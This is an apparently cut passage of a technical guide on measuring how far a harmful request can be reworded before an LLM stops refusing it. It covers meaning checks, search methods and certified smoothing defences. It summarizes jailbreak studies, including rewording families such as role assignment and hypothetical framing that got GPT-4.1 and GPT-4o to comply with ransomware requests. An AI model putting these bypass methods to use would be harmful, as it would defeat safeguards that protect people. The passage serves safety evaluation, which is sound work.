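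A correlation of 0.36 is modest, and the comparison of averages may be misleading. GPT-4 wrote all ten paraphrases, so they may resemble one another more than any of them resembles the original. In that case the worst paraphrase would look distant even if it were no farther from the original than the other nine. A better test would compare its distance from the original with theirs.

Fu and Barez scored answers to ordinary instructions, not refusals, and safety was only one of the 19 qualities in the score. Their finding is also about the worst paraphrase, whereas the failure distance depends on the nearest paraphrase that fails. If the same pattern held for refusals, a search that stayed close to the original wording would tend to miss the most serious failures, but it could still find the nearest one.

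Embeddings from the tested model make sense for studying that one model, but not for comparing models, because each model has its own internal scale. Doubling every number in a layer would double every straight-line distance between prompts, even though the prompts stayed the same. To measure a failure distance, evaluators should use the same separate embedding model for all the models they test.

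### Two-way entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. If each entails the other, they have the same meaning. Natural language inference models label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, so an evaluator can run one in both directions and accept a pair only if the label is entailment both times. With an accurate model, this test would reject the inserted "not", because "these mushrooms are safe" and "these mushrooms are not safe" contradict each other. It would accept a translation if the model worked in both languages.

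A question is neither true nor false, so an evaluator can prepare each prompt for this test by turning it into a statement, such as "The user wants to know which mushrooms are safe to eat".

The evaluator must also decide whether a narrower version of a request counts as the same request. "The user wants to know how to repair a bicycle's rear brake" entails "The user wants to know how to repair a bicycle brake", but not the other way round, so two-way entailment would reject the narrower prompt. However, a narrower version of a harmful request is often harmful too.

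Gong and colleagues compared two-way entailment with an embedding check that accepted any pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They used 100 rewritten responses from a language model, and asked people whether each rewrite gave the same amount of actionable information as the original. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Two-way entailment | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and people agreed | 54 | 53 |
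| Accepted, but people disagreed | 6 | 7 |
| Rejected, but people would have accepted | 21 | 22 |
| Rejected, and people agreed | 19 | 18 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that entailment is the more reliable check, but it was right on 73 of 100 responses and the other method on 71. A check that accepted everything would have been right on 75, because people accepted 75 of the rewrites. Of the rewrites that the entailment check accepted, 90% were good, compared with 75% of all the rewrites, though it still accepted 6 of the 25 bad ones. The rewrites were of responses, and the figures might differ for requests.

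If the admissibility check wrongly rejects a prompt, the search may miss a near failure and report a distance that is too long, but that distance is still a valid upper bound. If the check wrongly accepts a prompt, the reported distance can be shorter than the true distance and so fail as an upper bound. A strict check is therefore safer when searching for failures. A proof that no failure lies within a radius needs a lenient check, because the proof has to cover every admissible prompt and a strict check would leave some out.

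The judge can catch some of these mistakes if it compares the response with the original request. Suppose the check wrongly accepts the question about which lock a neighbour should buy as a version of the burglary request. The response will give no substantive help with burglary, so the judge won't count it as a failed refusal. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases will miss the mistake and count the response as a failed refusal.

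Entailment is a yes-or-no judgment, so it suits a check on admissibility, but it doesn't measure how much the wording has changed. An inference model can also give a probability, but that number measures the model's confidence that the entailment holds, and it can be high even when the prompt has been completely rewritten.

### Asking a person or a model

The most direct check is to show someone both prompts and ask whether they make the same request, but the wording of the question matters. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) reports a human check in which two judges marked each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even when the meanings are different. The mushroom requests with and without "not" could be judged similar for this reason. Asking whether the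 changes preserve the meaning avoids this problem.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* describes a second check that suits refusals well. Judges classified the original and altered sentences in a shuffled mix, and the researchers compared each original's label with that of its altered version. For refusals, a reader would see the changed prompt on its own and say whether a model should refuse it.

An admissible prompt has to make the same request as the original and still deserve a refusal. Checking only the second condition would admit prompts that make a different harmful request. Checking only that the meaning is the same isn't enough either, because the correct label doesn't always stay the same when the meaning does. Morris and colleagues give the example of classifying passages as Modern or Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

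A language model can answer these questions much more cheaply than people can, but its accuracy must be checked against human labels, like that of any other judge. It should not be the model under test, because a model that doesn't recognise a harmful request in its new wording may also report that the request has changed. The evaluator would then discard the prompts that the model fails to refuse.

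A rating from 1 to 5 would work poorly as a distance, because people who agree that two prompts make the same request will rate nearly all admissible prompts 4 or 5. The scale therefore cannot distinguish a corrected typo from a full rewrite.

### Measuring how ordinary the wording is

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, limit prompts in a different way. They measure how likely the wording of a prompt is, using a very simple model of which token follows which. The probability that token b follows token a is

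P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs),

with 1 added to the count of every pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. For a stretch of text with m pairs of neighbouring tokens,

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₘ)^(1/m).

If the two pairs in a three-token text have probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, the text's perplexity is the square root of 10 × 1,000, which is 100. Rarer pairs give higher perplexity.

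Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. They used the counts to measure perplexity in an eight-token window that moves along the prompt, and set a maximum of 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary text stays under. Because the counts don't depend on the model under test, every model is measured on the same scale. This is an advantage over the more common practice of calculating perplexity with the tested model. An evaluator can also look up which pair of tokens caused a high value.

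Perplexity doesn't work as a distance between prompts because it scores one text at a time. Subtracting one prompt's score from the other's doesn't help, since a question about mushrooms and a question about train times can have the same perplexity. Inserting "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning but usually leaves ordinary English, so the score may hardly change.

Translation gives erratic results. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests from HarmBench into twelve languages and recorded how many exceeded the maximum:

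| Language | Share over the maximum |
|---|---|
| English (original) | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Korean | 0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| German | 29.0% |
| French | 37.7% |
| Czech | 51.7% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% |

The text collection was officially English only, although it contained some text in other languages, and Boreiko and colleagues warn that tokenizers built around English handle other languages badly. A limit on perplexity would exclude most of the Finnish prompts and none of the Chinese ones, even though the requests were the same.

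Perplexity is still worth recording along with distance. A string of random-looking tokens and a plain sentence that each cause a failure may both be ten edits from the original prompt, but ordinary users are far more likely to type the sentence.

### A workable procedure

The evaluator should choose the meaning check, the distances and the embedding model before the search starts, and use the same ones for every model and search method. The evaluator should also run a short trial on harmless pairs, including negated sentences, translations, misspellings and full paraphrases, to see what these tools can and cannot do. If the embedding model puts "safe" and "not safe" closer together than a sentence and its translation, it isn't reliable enough for deciding which prompts are admissible.

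During the search, every changed prompt goes through the meaning check, which can be two-way entailment or a clearly worded question put to a separate model. Only prompts that pass can be used to set a failure distance.

For each failure, the evaluator should report at least two distances. An edit count in words and a cosine distance from an independent embedding model make a good pair, because they go wrong in different ways. In an invented example, a search finds three admissible prompts at which refusal fails:

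| Rewording | Edited words | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two misspelled words | 2 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrase | 9 | 0.04 |
| Translation | 14 | 0.07 |

The failure distance is at most 2 in edited words and at most 0.04 in cosine distance, but these bounds come from different prompts. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that it refuses the misspelled version. If nothing else changes, the shortest known distance in words rises from 2 to 9, which looks like a great improvement, while the shortest known cosine distance stays at 0.04. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would misjudge the effect of the retraining. The two measures can be combined into a single distance, but only after deciding how many edited words count as equal to a given change in the embedding.

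A cosine distance of 0.04 also means little by itself, because embedding models differ in how widely they spread texts out. It is easier to interpret when compared with the distances between human-confirmed paraphrases, as in "closer than 80% of confirmed paraphrase pairs."

Finally, a person should verify the meaning check by reading every prompt that sets a failure distance alongside the original request. They should decide whether the two make the same request and whether a model should refuse the changed prompt. The person who confirms that the response gives substantive help can do this at the same time.

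People should also label a random sample of the prompts that the check accepted and another of those it rejected, since the rejected ones show how many admissible prompts were kept out of the search. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, people accepted 21 of 40 rewrites that the entailment check had rejected. Small samples give only a rough error rate. Six mistakes among 60 accepted rewrites are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 20%, so choosing between two similar checks requires several hundred labelled pairs or more.

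## Searching for the nearest failure

Once an evaluator has a judge, a distance and a meaning check, the search for an upper bound on the failure distance can begin. It works outwards from the original request:

1. Put the original request to the model several times. If refusal already fails, the failure distance is 0 and the search is over.
2. Produce changed prompts and measure how far each one is from the original.
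3. Discard the inadmissible ones.
4. Put the rest to the model, nearest first, and judge the responses.
5. Check any apparent failure, and record its distance if it holds up.

Suppose the nearest confirmed failure is five edited words away. Prompts at a distance of five or more can no longer improve the bound, so the evaluator should spend the rest of the budget on new prompts at distances of one to four.

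If the search finds no failure, the evaluator should record "none found within the budget" and describe that budget: how many admissible prompts were tested at each distance, how many responses the model gave to each, and where the prompts came from. Recording the distance as "infinite" would be wrong because the search covered only some of the admissible prompts.

### Fixed sets and adaptive searches

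An evaluator can write all the changed prompts in advance and give every model the same set, or search adaptively, using each model's responses to earlier prompts to choose the next ones.

A fixed set of rewordings makes comparisons simple. If the set is a random sample from a defined population, it also gives an estimate of how often rewordings in that population get past the refusal. An adaptive search can't give this estimate because it steers towards failures. But it can follow up near misses, so it tends to find failures closer to the original prompt. The evaluator can also run both and keep the shorter distance.

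The choice of search can greatly change the result. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues on 12 recent defences. The original evaluations of these defences had found failure rates near zero, but searches adapted to each defence had success rates above 90%.

### Twenty-five rewordings of each request

*Prompt Injection Evaluations*, by Thomas Heverin, is a clear example of a fixed set. Heverin started with requests for malicious material, such as ransom notes and software that records keystrokes, and kept only those that the model refused, which left 66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o. Both models would have had a 100% refusal rate on a benchmark of the original wordings.

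Heverin then tested 25 rewordings of each request, of five types. The rewordings assigned the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added limits, made the request hypothetical, or moved it towards general concepts. Heverin coded the responses by hand and counted both partial and full compliance as failures.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 1,649 | 1,625 |
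| Refusal | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Partial compliance | 1.70% | 0.98% |
| Full compliance | 3.58% | 3.38% |
| Requests with at least one failure | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| The same share if failures were independent | 74% | 67% |

The last row is the calculated share of requests that would have at least one failure if every rewording had the same independent chance of failing. For GPT-4.1, that is 1 − 0.9472²⁵, or about 74%. The real share was less than half of that because failures clustered. GPT-4.1's 87 failures came from 21 requests, about four each, and GPT-4o's 71 came from 18. The difference between the two models is three requests, which could easily be chance.

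The type of material mattered more than the family of rewording. GPT-4.1 failed on 24.0% of the rewordings that asked for ransomware text, 9.3% of those for keystroke-recording code and none of those for malware code. GPT-4o's figures were 16.0%, 6.7% and zero. The family of rewording was only weakly associated with the outcome (0.088 and 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1).

One reason to doubt that a third of these requests have a nearby failure is that some rewordings may not be admissible. Several families of rewordings can ask for less detail, and one explicitly includes requests for "high-level or non-operational descriptions". A model could reasonably refuse to write ransomware but answer a general question about how it works.

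Some of the failures may also be due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, as the models in *The Instability of Safety* did. Sending the model each original request 25 times and counting how many requests fail at least once would control for this. If more requests failed when reworded, the difference would then be due to the wording.

### Why failures cluster

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this kind of clustering by giving each request its own probability of failure per attempt. They draw these probabilities from a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two shape parameters called α and β. For a large number of attempts N,

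share of requests with at least one failure ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, the share rises slowly, because the easy requests fail early and the remaining ones have very low probabilities.

A Beta distribution with α = 0.16 and β = 2.84 comes close to both of Heverin's figures for GPT-4.1. It gives an average failure rate of 5.3%, and 32% of requests have at least one failure in 25 attempts. That share rises to 45% after 100 attempts and 62% after 1,000. If every attempt had the same 5.3% chance of failing, it would pass 99% after 100. Two figures are far too few to establish the shape of the curve, so this is an illustration, not a forecast for GPT-4.1.

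The statistical model also assumes that every request has some chance of failing, however small, so the predicted share eventually approaches 100%. It therefore cannot identify requests that the language model would refuse in every admissible wording.

### Measuring mixed outcomes with entropy

Heverin also summarizes the outcomes with Shannon entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of results is:

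H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃),

where the three values of p are the shares of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, and a share of zero adds nothing. If all 25 responses are refusals, H is 0. If one is full compliance, H is 0.24 bits. The maximum, with equal shares of all three, is 1.58 bits. Pooling all the responses gives 0.346 bits for GPT-4.1 and 0.293 for GPT-4o. The median for individual requests was 0 for both models, because most requests had no failures.

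Entropy measures how inconsistent a model's responses are, not how dangerous they are. A model that complied with all 25 rewordings would score 0, the same as one that refused them all. A model with 24 failures and one refusal would score 0.24, as would one with 24 refusals and one failure. Two failures give 0.40 bits if both are full compliance but 0.48 if one is only partial, so the less harmful result gets the higher score. The pooled figure also doesn't show whether failures are clustered, because it depends only on the overall share of each type of response. A count of failures per request is easier to interpret.

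Neither the count nor the entropy measures distance. Heverin's families group the rewordings by kind of change, not by their distance from the original. The study shows that some requests have a failure among their 25 rewordings, but not whether those failures are two words away or twenty. An evaluator with the prompts could measure this without running the models again.

The same unevenness affects harmless requests. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied models that accept one phrasing of a harmless request and reject a close paraphrase. It found that the overall rate of wrongful refusals can hide where these contradictions occur, and that stricter refusal does not always come with more contradictions.

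### Grading the changes

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, does grade changes by size, although mostly for arithmetic. The study takes 100 school maths problems and changes them in seven ways, with five levels of severity for each. Five of the seven families use this measure of change:

severity = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters in the two texts and T is their combined length. The measure has the same weakness as edit distance. Inserting "not" into the mushroom question from the previous section scores 0.05, while replacing "safe to eat" with "edible" scores 0.18. Golsefid therefore checks meaning separately, using language models for most families, and 4,473 of 5,673 candidate tests passed all the checks.

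Golsefid labels each test by its measured severity, not by the severity requested from the program that wrote it. If the program is asked for a level 3 change but produces a level 2 change, the test counts as level 2. Refusal tests need the same rule, because a language model asked for a slight rewording may return a complete rewrite. However, the boundaries between levels differ by family, so level 3 for paraphrases and level 3 for spelling errors are not the same amount of change.

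Six of the families test reasoning. They paraphrase an arithmetic problem, add typos, change the layout, insert irrelevant sentences, pad the text or add conflicting instructions, and the model should still solve the problem. Only the seventh, Knowledge Boundary, concerns refusal. Its 389 tests make the problem impossible to answer, and the model should say so, but none contains a harmful request.

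| Why the problem has no answer | Share that models refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| Level 1: missing information | 92–95% |
| Level 2: fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| Level 3: a value nobody can know yet | 36–74% |
| Level 4: a fabricated entity | 33–67% |
| Level 5: an impossible premise | 7–8% for three models, 47% for the fourth |

These five levels are types of problem and don't measure how much a prompt has changed. A model that handles level 2 but not level 3 has trouble with a particular type of question, and this isn't evidence of how much the wording can change.

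Golsefid summarizes each family with a Collapse Point, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own accuracy on the original problems. On the Knowledge Boundary tests, o4-mini collapsed at level 3 and the much smaller phi4-mini at level 5. But o4-mini solved 98% of the original problems and phi4-mini only 72%, so their thresholds were 78% and 58%. No model scored above 67% at level 4, so phi4-mini would have collapsed by level 4 under o4-mini's threshold. A relative threshold measures how much a model has declined, but it can make a weak model look more robust than a strong one.

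An evaluator could also define a Collapse Point for harmful requests, but it would depend on the average result at each level, whereas the failure distance depends on the worst one. Suppose there are ten requests with ten rewordings each at every level, and the model fails to refuse exactly one rewording of each request at every level. It refuses 90% of the prompts at each level, so it has no Collapse Point if it refused all the originals, even though every request has a failure at level 1.

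### What a failed search can show

If 100 randomly chosen rewordings all produce refusals, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of such rewordings fail, leaving aside chance variation in the responses. But if a request has a million admissible rewordings within the radius, nearly 30,000 of them could still fail, and a few of those would be enough to set the failure distance.

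A search can also fail because it is weak or something obstructs it, which is why Chen and colleagues call the 62–88% robustness they measured for randomised defences a loose upper bound.

Even the original wording can look safe only because the model has answered it too few times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models without changing a word. They compared one response at temperature 0 with 10,000 responses at temperature 1 and counted the requests with at least one harmful response:

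| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Under an "any of 10,000" rule, 74% of the requests have a failure distance of 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models that tie at 1.6% differ by ten percentage points under this rule. An automated judge labelled the responses. If it wrongly flagged just one refusal in 10,000, with independent errors, 63% of the requests that a model always refused would appear to have a failure. The table is strong evidence that sampling a single response per request misses rare failures, but the exact percentages need human checks.

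Sampling a model 10,000 times for every prompt in a search would take a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the copy. If 250 of 500 responses from the copy are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those, the estimated probability of a harmful response from the original is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's internals.

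They also found that ordinary rewrites, not meant to cause a failure, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Two rewordings that produce only refusals in a small test may therefore have very different probabilities of producing a harmful response.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to predict the result of a larger search. They estimate the failure probability p of each prompt in a small sample and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Then they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

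log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where n means that one prompt in n scores at least ψ. The line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a larger sample.

In an invented example, one prompt in 10 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 100 million, and one in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. If each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts also halves the number of zeros in the failure probability, as it did here from eight to four, one prompt in 1,000 should have a probability of at least 1 in 100, and one in 10,000 should have a probability of at least 1 in 10. A test of 100 prompts with one response each would almost certainly find no failure, but a test of 10,000 could well find one.

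Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that the larger set of prompts comes from the same source as the sample, so it applies to a longer run of the same search, but not to a better search or to prompts at distances the sample did not cover.

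### Search effort as a second axis

Two searches can report the same distance after very different amounts of work. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure that work in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. For one pass through a model, they use the standard approximation

operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

Generating a 300-token response with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4.2 trillion operations. The total for a search includes the operations for the model under test, the judge and any other model the search uses.

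The risk-compute curve plots the share of requests with a failure against the average number of operations per request. One summary of the curve, the compute to 50% risk, is the average number of operations used per request by the time half of the requests have failed. It is infinite if the search never reaches half. Another summary, average efficiency, is based on the area under the curve and is meant to give the risk gained per operation. As written, its formula gives the average risk over the compute budget, but the reported values are in risk per trillion operations, which requires dividing by compute once more.

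Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with up to ten queries per request. Their searches included a cheap one that applies fixed templates and an expensive optimiser with full access to the model. These are some of the results on 200 HarmBench requests, with compute in trillions of operations:

| Model | Templates: success rate | Templates: compute to 50% | Optimiser: success rate | Optimiser: compute to 50% |
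|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | not reached |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much compute to reach 50% with the optimiser, but less than 3 times as much with templates. Much of the 20-fold increase could come from size alone, because the larger model has about 15 times the parameters and each query therefore takes about 15 times the operations. The lower success rate, 73% instead of 99%, is better evidence that the larger model resists this search.

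SafeRL, a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, was slightly harder to break than the original with templates but much easier with the optimiser. With a third search, in which another model rewrites the prompt, the original did better at low compute and SafeRL did better at high compute. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two searches on GPT-4.1-mini, where the search with the lower success rate on the first attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth. Because rankings can reverse in this way, a success rate at a single amount of compute or number of attempts is incomplete, as is a refusal rate at a single radius.

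All of Ehghaghi and colleagues' results depend on a single judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that labelled none of 128 compliant responses correctly in Bin Safi's experiment. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave it different instructions, so it may have done better here, but the exact heights of the curves need checking before anyone relies on them. The researchers acknowledge that the judge can make errors and that the number of operations is only a proxy for real effort. Someone using a public chatbot doesn't pay for its computation, but may reach a message limit or lose the account.

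Effort also measures how hard a failure is to find, which distance does not. Suppose one request has a single failing prompt among 50,000 admissible one-word changes. Its failure distance is 1, but finding that prompt by trying the changes in random order would take about 25,000 attempts on average. Another request fails when a user translates it. This failure is farther away, at a distance of 14 words, but the user finds it in one attempt. A better search method can reduce the effort needed to find a failure, but it doesn't change the failure's distance.

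Evaluators can report both by drawing a separate robustness curve for each budget. In this invented example, each figure is the share of requests for which the search has found no failure within the radius:

| Admissible prompts tested per request | Radius 2 | Radius 5 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 70% | 45% |

The last tenfold increase in search effort lowered the figure by only one point at radius 2, but by 25 points at radius 10. A larger budget would probably find many more failures at radius 10, so the bound there is likely to be loose. The steady figure at radius 2 is more encouraging, but a different search could still lower it.

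## Proving that no failure lies within a radius

A search can only lower the upper bound on a failure distance. Raising the lower bound requires proving that the model refuses every admissible prompt within a radius, including the many that nobody will test. The most practical technique for large models is randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed for images. It replaces a single decision about a prompt with the average decision over many randomly altered copies. Changing a few tokens can shift that average by only a limited amount, and this limit holds however the system makes its decisions.

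The main certificates for language models cover a separate detector, a program that labels each prompt harmful or harmless before the chat model answers. If the whole system declines every prompt that the detector flags, the detector's certified radius is also a lower bound on the system's failure distance. The certificates don't cover the chat model's own refusals, so the model has no such guarantee without the detector.

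### Averaging over masked copies

The simplest version of smoothing hides tokens at random. In the system that Chen and colleagues certify, it works like this:

1. Copy the prompt many times. In each copy, replace every token with a blank, called a mask, with probability b.
2. Have another model fill in the blanks, because many detectors handle text with gaps badly.
3. Run the detector on each copy.
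4. Calculate the share of copies that the detector flags as harmful. This is the smoothed score.
5. Flag the prompt if its smoothed score is at least a threshold t.

The proof compares two prompts of the same length that differ in d tokens. If both are masked at the same positions, the masks hide all d differing tokens with probability b^d. The two masked copies are then identical, so the detector treats them the same way.

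With probability 1 − b^d, at least one differing token stays visible. The detector could do anything with those copies, so the proof allows for the worst case, in which it flags every such copy of the original prompt and none of the changed prompt. If the original has a smoothed score of at least p, then

score of the changed prompt ≥ p − (1 − b^d).

With b = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the score stays at or above 0.4 after one substitution, 0.15 after two and 0.025 after three. If the threshold is 0.1, the certified radius is 2. In general, the changed prompt is certain to be at or above the threshold when b^d ≥ 1 − p + t, so the certified radius is

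log(1 − p + t) / log b, rounded down.

Chen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't give a better bound, because some detector with that p would perform exactly as badly as the worst case. Proving a larger radius would require more information about the detector.

Smoothing can also replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them. The principle is the same, but the calculation is longer because both prompts can produce the same altered copy with different probabilities. For the same p and b, random replacement gives a radius at least as large as masking does, under a mild condition on b. With the 50,257-token vocabulary used in the experiments, the two radii are nearly always equal.

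### The largest radius the settings allow

Nobody can run the detector on every possible masking of a prompt, so evaluators estimate the score from a sample. Chen and colleagues used a million copies of each harmful request, b = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.000046. If the detector flags all million copies, the true score could still be slightly below 1. The one-sided 99% lower confidence bound is

p = 0.01^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999954.

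That makes 1 − p + t about 0.0000506. Since 0.1⁴ is 0.0001 and 0.1⁵ is 0.00001, the proof works for four substitutions and fails for five. The same calculation with fewer copies or a higher threshold gives a smaller radius:

| Copies, all flagged | Threshold t | 1 − p + t | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.000046 | 0.0000506 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.000046 | 0.000506 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.1000046 | 0 |

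No detector could improve on these results for masking at these settings. Results are worse for most requests because the masks sometimes hide whatever made the request harmful. If the harmfulness depends on two tokens, both are hidden in 1% of copies. A detector that lets those copies through has a score of at most 0.99, which gives a radius of 1, matching the K − 1 limit.

Images allow much larger radii than text. Chen and colleagues point out that with the usual image noise, a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5 can be enough to certify a large radius. In text with b = 0.1, even a score of 0.9 is too low to certify any radius. Two similar images look much alike after heavy noise, but the masked copies of two prompts match only when the masks hide every difference. If the prompts differ in three tokens, this happens once in a thousand copies.

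The formula also explains why the published certificates cover detectors. In principle, an evaluator could smooth the chat model itself and have a judge mark each response as safe or unsafe, so that the smoothed score is the probability of a safe response. But at b = 0.1, the proof can guarantee a score of at most 0.01 after two substitutions. A detector can be set to refuse at a score of 0.01, but guaranteeing only a 1% chance of a safe response would not make the chat model safe.

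### Published radii

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 requests from AdvBench. Each detector was a general language model instructed to label prompts. The table gives the average certified radius when smoothing covers the whole request, with the K − 1 limit for comparison. The last row uses SmoothLLM's method of altering characters, so its radius is measured in characters instead of tokens.

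| Smoothing method | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | K − 1 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking (tokens) | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| Random replacement (tokens) | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 | 4.04 |

The best token result, 2.02 for GPT-4o, is close to the limit of 2.12, but it covers very few of the ways people rephrase a request. Replacing "safe to eat" with "edible" in the earlier mushroom question takes three word edits, two of them deletions, and the proof doesn't cover deletions or insertions.

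Each radius holds with 99% confidence for one request. Across 50 requests, the chance that at least one lower bound on p is too high could be up to 40%, although a small error in p often leaves the radius unchanged.

The radius also depends on which model fills in the blanks. The main results used a diffusion language model, which learns to restore corrupted text. When Chen and colleagues used Vicuna or Llama 3, the average radius fell to zero because these models didn't follow the instructions reliably. With GPT-4o filling the blanks and Llama 3 as the detector, the average radius under masking rose from 1.82 to 2.76.

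A radius of 2.76 is above the K − 1 limit, although it looks better than 1.82. If the estimates of K are right, the certified region for some requests must include harmless texts, which the detector provably flags. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can rebuild a harmful-looking request from its context even after the harmful words are gone.

### The price of a low threshold

A threshold of 0.000046 means that the system flags a prompt if the detector flags at least about one in 22,000 of its copies. Harmless prompts can easily reach that level. For example, masking hides the word "move" in a tenth of the copies of "How do I move into my neighbour's house?" If the model that fills the blanks writes "break" in one of every 2,000 of those copies, and the detector flags the results, the score is 0.00005 and the system refuses the question.

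Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions. They made 100,000 altered copies of each prompt. When the detector flagged none of them, the 99% upper confidence bound on that prompt's score was 0.000046. They acknowledge that the test doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general, because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold. They also told the detector to label unclear requests safe, which should reduce false alarms but may cause it to miss some harmful requests.

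Raising the threshold would make false alarms less likely, but it quickly removes the guarantee. These are the results for masking, averaged over the Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-4o detectors:

| Threshold | Largest possible radius | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 4 | 1.64 |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

A low threshold also takes a lot of computation to apply. The certificate covers the exact smoothed score, but a working system has to estimate that score for every prompt it receives. If a changed prompt's score is at the threshold, the system needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. With 100 copies, the chance is less than 0.5%. A developer who ran the detector on 100 copies to save money would have a much weaker defence than the certified one. The certification took about two weeks on eight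 high-end graphics processors.

### Suffixes and repeated requests

Certified radii are much larger in a narrower test, which Chen and colleagues call the suffix setting. The first ten tokens of the request are fixed, twenty repetitions of a padding string follow the request, and smoothing applies only to the text after the tenth token. With b = 0.25 and Llama 3 as the detector, the average certified radius was 6.57 tokens for masking, 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 5.26 characters for SmoothLLM.

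The figure of 6.41 counts substitutions after the tenth token, including those in the padding. It is not a guarantee against any six tokens a user might add, or against changes to the first ten. AdvBench requests are short, so the first ten tokens probably contain most of the harmful request, which would explain why the detector rarely misses it.

A second test repeated each request several times within one prompt. The table compares both tests with the ordinary one. All three use masking, with Llama 3 as the detector. The largest possible radius is again the radius if the detector flags all million copies.

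| Masking probability b | Largest possible radius | Single request | Five copies of the request | Suffix setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.82 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 1.44 | 6.84 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.94 | not tested | 12.35 |

Heavier masking raises the maximum radius, but with a single copy of the request it lowers the average radius because it hides the harmful words more often. With five copies, or with the first ten tokens always visible, enough evidence remains for the average to come close to the maximum. The radius then depends almost entirely on the threshold, the number of samples and b, and very little on the detector.

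The repeated requests also show how much the method leaves uncertified. With five copies, the average K − 1 limit is 14.60, but the average radius for random replacement with b = 0.25 rose only from 1.06 to 6.62. Chen and colleagues calculated that even a perfect detector could reach at most 7.96 with that amount of noise.

If b is 1 in the suffix setting, the certified radius is infinite, because smoothing destroys everything after the tenth token and nothing written there can change the decision. The detector therefore also can't respond to text there that changes the request. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful question followed by an instruction not to answer it, which a person might reasonably call harmless.

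### Erase-and-check and SmoothLLM

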